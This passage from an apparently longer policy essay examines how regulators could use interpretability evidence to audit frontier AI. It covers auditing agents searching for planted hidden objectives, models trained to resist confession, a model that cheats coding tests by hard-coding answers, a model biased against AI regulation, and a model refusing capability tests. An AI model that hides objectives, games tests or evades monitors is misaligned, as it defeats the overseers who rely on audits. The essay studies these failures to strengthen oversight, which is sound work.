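| None | 35.5% |
| A second AI writes many passages for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| A second AI gets the model to write messages as if it were the user | 53.2% |
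| A second AI supplies the opening words of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Records of test conversations from another auditing program | 30.9% |
| Changing the model's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

None of the three best tools examines the model's internals. Tools that do examine them raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models with the stronger training against confession. Changing activations to encourage honesty did particularly badly because the altered models confessed to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on these false confessions.

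Sometimes a tool found a real clue that the agent failed to use. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder showed that features for programming-contest formats were active, but the agent asked general coding questions and missed the cheating. In another case, features about AI governance led the agent to a model's bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 attempts, compared with 1 of 16 with ordinary chat. Two of the tools that don't look inside the model succeeded in 15 of 16.

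The auditor was a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a more capable one might use the clues better. Still, the results are a reason not to require a particular interpretability tool, because giving an auditor another tool can make its work worse.

The results also show that a clean audit may be weak evidence. Across all tools, the average success rate was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a product has a hidden objective, and an auditor who never raises false alarms finds nothing. The chance falls to about 5% if the auditor would catch 51.3% of such objectives, but only to about 8% if the auditor would catch 22.2%. The regulator would need to know which group the product resembles, and nobody knows that for frontier models.

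### Why planted faults may mislead

Researchers call models with planted faults "model organisms". They usually make one by briefly training a finished model on a narrow set of examples. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) showed that this training can leave obvious marks.

Researchers ran 10,000 passages of ordinary web text through a model before and after training it on a narrow subject, and averaged the difference in its activations over the first few words. They then added that difference to the model's activations while it answered unrelated questions. With the difference added, a model trained to hold false beliefs about cake baking was asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist and began writing about a cake-baking method. An AI auditor given this information was more than twice as good at identifying the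 general subject of the training as auditors that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying the details.

Minder and colleagues found that mixing unrelated text into narrow training removed most of the mark that such training leaves on a model. A fault that arose during ordinary training, across billions of varied examples, might therefore leave no such mark.

Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the training method matters. They planted three harmless quirks in small language models: the false cake facts, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military conversations. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. One of their tools was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

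The oracle identified the quirk 41.1% of the time, on average, in models that had learned it directly. The rate fell to 16.3% when a fresh model learned the quirk only by copying the answers of one of those models, and to 10.8% when the researchers worked the quirk into the model's original training, which is probably the closest to how a natural fault arises. Mixing in unrelated data did not reliably make the test harder. In eight comparisons with the oracle, it lowered the success rate twice, raised it twice and made little difference four times.

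Planting a fault can also make a model harder to audit than a real product. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found in *How to train your model organism* that narrow training often damages a model's general abilities. Some models that learned to answer only "yes" or "no" about buying cars could no longer explain their decisions when asked. Across 19 models from the quirk study, a tool that translates activations into words worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement). So a tool could fail in an auditing game because training had damaged the test model.

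Wang and colleagues suggest undoing some of the damage by mixing the faulty model with the original:

new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × faulty weights

When q is 1, the model has the whole fault and all the damage. Lowering q makes the model more like the original but weakens the fault, so the researchers have to look for a value that balances the two.

These experiments show that a developer should not make its own test models, because it could plant faults with a method that leaves clear marks and then truthfully report a high detection rate. A regulator would do better to have someone else plant several kinds of fault in several ways, and to report the worst result as well as the average. The experiments do not show that auditors would always do worse on natural faults, since planted faults can be either easier or harder to find.

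### Whether three kinds of evidence are independent

Seth and Sankarapu's pilot combines a probe, a patching result and a before-and-after comparison, on the assumption that the three together are harder to fake than any one alone. That holds only to the extent that the three can fail independently.

Suppose three kinds of evidence each have a 10% chance of supporting a false claim. If they fail independently, the chance that all three support it is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. If there is also a 5% chance of a common cause that misleads all three, the chance that a false claim passes rises to about 5.1%, roughly 50 times as high. Nearly all of that risk comes from the common cause, so a fourth kind of evidence with the same weakness would hardly reduce it.

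*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) classifies probe results as evidence of association and patching results as evidence from intervention. If a probe detects information that the model never uses, patching should show that the information is unused, because changing it should not affect the model's behaviour.

Comparing the model before and after training adds less, because it only repeats the same probe or circuit test on an older model. If the probe is detecting a more formal tone that the model learned in safety training, the older model will still lack the signal. The developer supplies the older version and could choose one that makes the contrast look good.

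A change that has the predicted effect also can't show that the developer has found the mechanism. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that adding any of infinitely many different directions to a model's activations at one layer can produce equivalent behaviour. The predicted effect is therefore compatible with many accounts of what the model normally does.

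The same developer trains the model, writes the test prompts and decides what to look for. Suppose it uses safety training to add a small component that recognises plainly worded requests for weapons and triggers a refusal. A probe will detect the component's signal, removing the component will stop the refusals, and the model from before safety training will not have it. All three results are correct, but the model may still help someone who disguises the request, because the component does not recognise it. The tests will miss this because none of the prompts was disguised.

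The verifier could make the evidence more independent by writing the prompts, training its own probe and choosing which earlier versions of the model to test from those the developer deposited during training. The developer could then no longer pick favourable prompts or versions, but it would still have shaped every model tested.

Seth and Sankarapu accept that any protocol creates pressure to pass it, and want future standards to treat resistance to gaming as a main design requirement. They say they would change their minds if, for example, a pilot found the three kinds of evidence no better than good behavioural tests at distinguishing a safe model from one that was cleverly hiding a fault. That comparison would require a model known to be hiding a fault, which today means planting the fault deliberately.

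### Explanations that must earn a guarantee

Wu and colleagues test explanations with compact proofs, which turn each explanation into a guaranteed minimum for a network's accuracy. Anyone with the weights can repeat the calculation, so nobody has to judge whether the explanation sounds right. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method on a simpler task.

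The networks received four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and had to give the largest. There are 64 × 64 × 64 × 64, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Running a network on all of them gives its exact accuracy without requiring any understanding of how it works, but it takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations.

Gross and colleagues found that the networks pay much more attention to larger numbers and copy whichever number they attend to. This let them check groups of questions together. They assumed the worst case for any part of a network that the explanation left out. Suppose the explanation implies that the right answer to some question scores 5 points higher than any other. If the unexplained parts could change that lead by at most 3 points, the network must be right. If they could change it by 6, the question counts as wrong, even if the network answers it correctly.

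The table gives average results for 151 networks:

| How much of the explanation the proof uses | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate operations |
|---|---|---|
| None (run every question) | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Part | 95.31% | 34 million |
| More, with a careful estimate of the errors | 70.2% | 2 million |
| More, with a cruder estimate of the errors | 34.9% | 2 million |

Brute force gives the best guarantee without any explanation, so a regulator would have to limit the computation allowed. Within a fixed limit, a better explanation should give a higher guarantee. Gross and colleagues found some evidence of this. Proofs of a given kind gave higher guarantees for networks that fitted the simplified description more closely. A developer could try 100 explanations and file the best one without misleading anyone, since every guarantee is true.

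*Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a study of what makes an explanation good, recommends the method because it tests accuracy and simplicity together. But the method only works for properties that someone can define exactly. Gross and colleagues can prove that a network usually picks the largest number because "largest" has an exact definition, but nobody has one for "has no hidden objective". A guarantee about averages also leaves room for rare failures, and someone hiding a fault would want it to be rare. For example, a guaranteed accuracy of at least 95.31% still allows about 787,000 wrong answers.

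The other obstacle is extending the proofs to larger networks. The networks studied had one layer and lacked some standard parts of a language model. Small unexplained errors can add up when each step of the proof must assume the worst case for the previous one. If every layer could double the error it receives, an error of 0.001 would exceed 1 after ten layers, and the guarantee would be useless. In practice most such errors probably cancel out, but the researchers know of no short proof of this.

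Later work has extended the method slowly. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) adds a formal proof for a kind of layer that earlier analyses had left unexplained, but again in a network that does clock arithmetic. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) notes that researchers have had to write a proof by hand for each model and task, and outlines how they could in principle build one from a crosscoder, a tool that finds features shared by several layers. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes an automatic search for circuits with provable guarantees, but the verification software it depends on cannot yet handle the most advanced models. Regulators therefore cannot yet require a compact proof about a frontier model.

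### Predictions registered in advance

Regulators could adopt a simpler safeguard now. Before any test, the developer would register its explanation, its method and settings, and a prediction. For example, it might predict that removing a certain component will lower the refusal rate by 60 to 80 percentage points. The verifier would then run the test. In Seth and Sankarapu's pilot, minimum scores are similarly set before the evaluation.

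Registration prevents a developer from running 324 analyses on the official test and filing the best, or from changing the explanation once the results are in. The regulator would need to limit how vague a prediction can be, since a prediction that the refusal rate will fall by 0 to 100 percentage points is almost always right.

The idea of registering predictions comes partly from medicine, where researchers register a trial before they recruit patients and cannot easily run it secretly beforehand. An AI developer, by contrast, owns the model, so it could run every analysis privately in an afternoon and then register the best result as a prediction. Registration is therefore useful only if the developer cannot already know the answer. The verifier would have to write new prompts after the developer had registered its prediction and deposited a fixed copy of the model. An explanation that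 had scored well by luck would then tend to do worse, as in the earlier example where the best of 100 explanations lost half its score on new prompts.

Testing registered predictions on new prompts doesn't help if the explanation is accurate but covers only harmless behaviour. A developer could register a true prediction about its model's refusal circuit, pass the test, and never mention the behaviour that worried it.

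### Undisclosed and randomly chosen tests

A developer can't prepare for a particular test if it doesn't know which one the regulator will use. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) traces this idea to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that civil service candidates would study everything if they could not predict the questions. Published criteria are easier to exploit. Some American law schools, for example, cut their full-time intake to raise the median test score that counted in a magazine's rankings.

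Ederer and colleagues modelled when secrecy helps an employer who wants effort on two tasks. The worker knows which task is easier, but the employer does not. If the employer announces the pay for each task, it cannot get every worker to do some of both, even by offering a choice of contracts. Instead, it announces two pay schemes, each favouring a different task, and says it will pick one at random. Workers who dislike risk then spread their effort to protect themselves.

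Suppose a developer has 10 units of effort to prepare its explanation for two tests, a changed-prompt test and a test that removes components. Each unit adds 1.2 points to the score on the changed-prompt test or 1 point to the score on the removal test. If the regulator announces that it will use the changed-prompt test, the developer spends all 10 units on it. If the regulator says it will choose the test by coin toss, a developer that dislikes risk might spend about 5.5 units on the changed-prompt test and 4.5 on the removal test, assuming it values a score at its square root. A developer that cares only about its average score would still spend all 10 units on the changed-prompt test, because moving any of them to the removal test would lower its average below 6 points.

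A pass mark changes this. If the pass mark is 5, the developer can guarantee a pass on both tests by spending about 4.2 units on changed prompts and 5 on removal. If it is 8, guaranteeing both would take about 14.7 units, which the developer doesn't have. Its best plan is then to prepare fully for one test and hope the coin flip selects it. A regulator that makes random tests too demanding therefore encourages developers to prepare for only one test, which random testing was meant to prevent.

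Secrecy also adds risk for the worker. Ederer and colleagues show that for any secret scheme of this kind, a published one could produce the same total effort with less risk. Secrecy is worthwhile only if the worker knows something the employer does not and dislikes risk enough, and the employer values balanced effort highly enough. An AI developer would have the private knowledge, and a refused licence would be a serious loss, but whether that would make a large company cautious is an open question. The result also comes from theory, not from observing regulators.

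The few frontier AI developers would each go through the process repeatedly, so they would learn the tests. Hsia and colleagues got past a hidden evaluator by training their own copies of it. A regulator could publish a large pool of tests and draw from it at random, which would also be fairer than judging companies by criteria they have never seen. Developers could then prepare for the whole pool, which would be fine if the tests covered everything the regulator cared about, but any fault the tests don't detect would remain hidden.

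### Disclosing choices and failures

A regulator that can't prevent selective reporting can still make it easier to see. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, proposes that the AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, publish a list of the points at which developers have to make judgement calls. Developers would explain what they chose at each point. The Office could compare and challenge their answers, but would not tell them what to choose.

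She gives an example from OpenAI's report on its GPT-6 Astra model. The model sometimes refused to attempt tests of its abilities, and OpenAI counted these refusals as successes. This risks overstating the model's abilities but avoids missing a dangerous one. The choice was defensible and OpenAI disclosed it, but did not distinguish it from a technical necessity. A list of such choices for interpretability could include the altered prompts in a patching test, the settings of an attribution method and the measure of faithfulness.

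Martino Lena's proposal would expose a choice that differs sharply from other developers' choices. It would not reveal analyses that a developer ran and abandoned, unless the developer admitted to them. To catch those, the regulator could require developers to run every analysis in a secure environment that keeps a log, though they could still try analyses privately first. A better check is for the verifier to repeat the analysis with all the reasonable choices. If 310 of the 324 combinations support the claim, the developer's selection hardly matters, but if only 12 do, the claim probably depends on it. This check may take too much compute for large models, where patching already takes a lot.

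Seth and Sankarapu's pilot requires failed reproductions to be published, which addresses selective reporting by the verifier. Suppose developers submit 20 claims for verification, of which 12 reproduce, 5 fail and 3 are withdrawn. If the verifier publishes only the successes, the method seems to work every time, while the full record shows 12 successes in 20 claims. The verifier would need to announce each claim when it arrives, because otherwise a developer could withdraw a failing one without any public record.

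Reproducing a result also doesn't show that it is correct. In the pilot, the verifier reruns the developer's own code, so it repeats any mistake in the code or in the choice of prompts. Seth and Sankarapu warn against treating "the probe reproduced" as proof that somebody has verified the property. A verifier that wrote its own code from the developer's description and used its own prompts would catch more of these mistakes, but would cost more.

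### Interpretability without a pass mark

Regulators could also encourage developers to use interpretability to look for problems but leave it out of the licence decision, just as the fixed wage in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model does not depend on measured performance. A developer would then lose nothing by reporting a bad score, so it would have little reason to train against a probe or choose a flattering circuit.

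A wrong explanation also does less harm when it is used to look for faults. In AuditBench, features about AI governance gave the agent an idea of what to ask, and the model's answers then showed its bias against regulation, so the features did not have to describe the model faithfully. Anyone could repeat those questions without access to the weights. A misleading feature would have wasted some of the agent's time, but in a licence application it could lead a regulator to approve an unsafe model.

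The drawback is that a developer may find a problem and do nothing about it. Martino Lena describes a case involving a related kind of evidence. In its report on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI disclosed that monitoring the model's written reasoning had become harder and less reliable. The company released the model anyway, relying on its underlying alignment (its tendency to behave as intended) as the main safeguard, and said it would not accept a further decline in monitoring. OpenAI may have been right about the risk, but nothing outside the company obliged it to act on the finding. One case cannot show how often developers ignore such results.

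A regulator could attach consequences to the faults a developer finds instead of to a score. A developer that found evidence of a problem would have to try to reproduce it in the model's behaviour, then repair it or explain publicly why it had not. There would still be no score to inflate, but each finding would now mean work and possibly delay, so a developer in a hurry could search less thoroughly and truthfully report that it had found very little.

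If outside auditors did the search, that temptation would go away, provided they had enough access and time. But the developer might then have a reason to build models that are harder to search. Lambin and Raizonville predict that this incentive arises when explainability helps the auditor much more than the firm. Such a choice would be hard to detect, because frontier models are already hard to understand even when nobody intends them to be.
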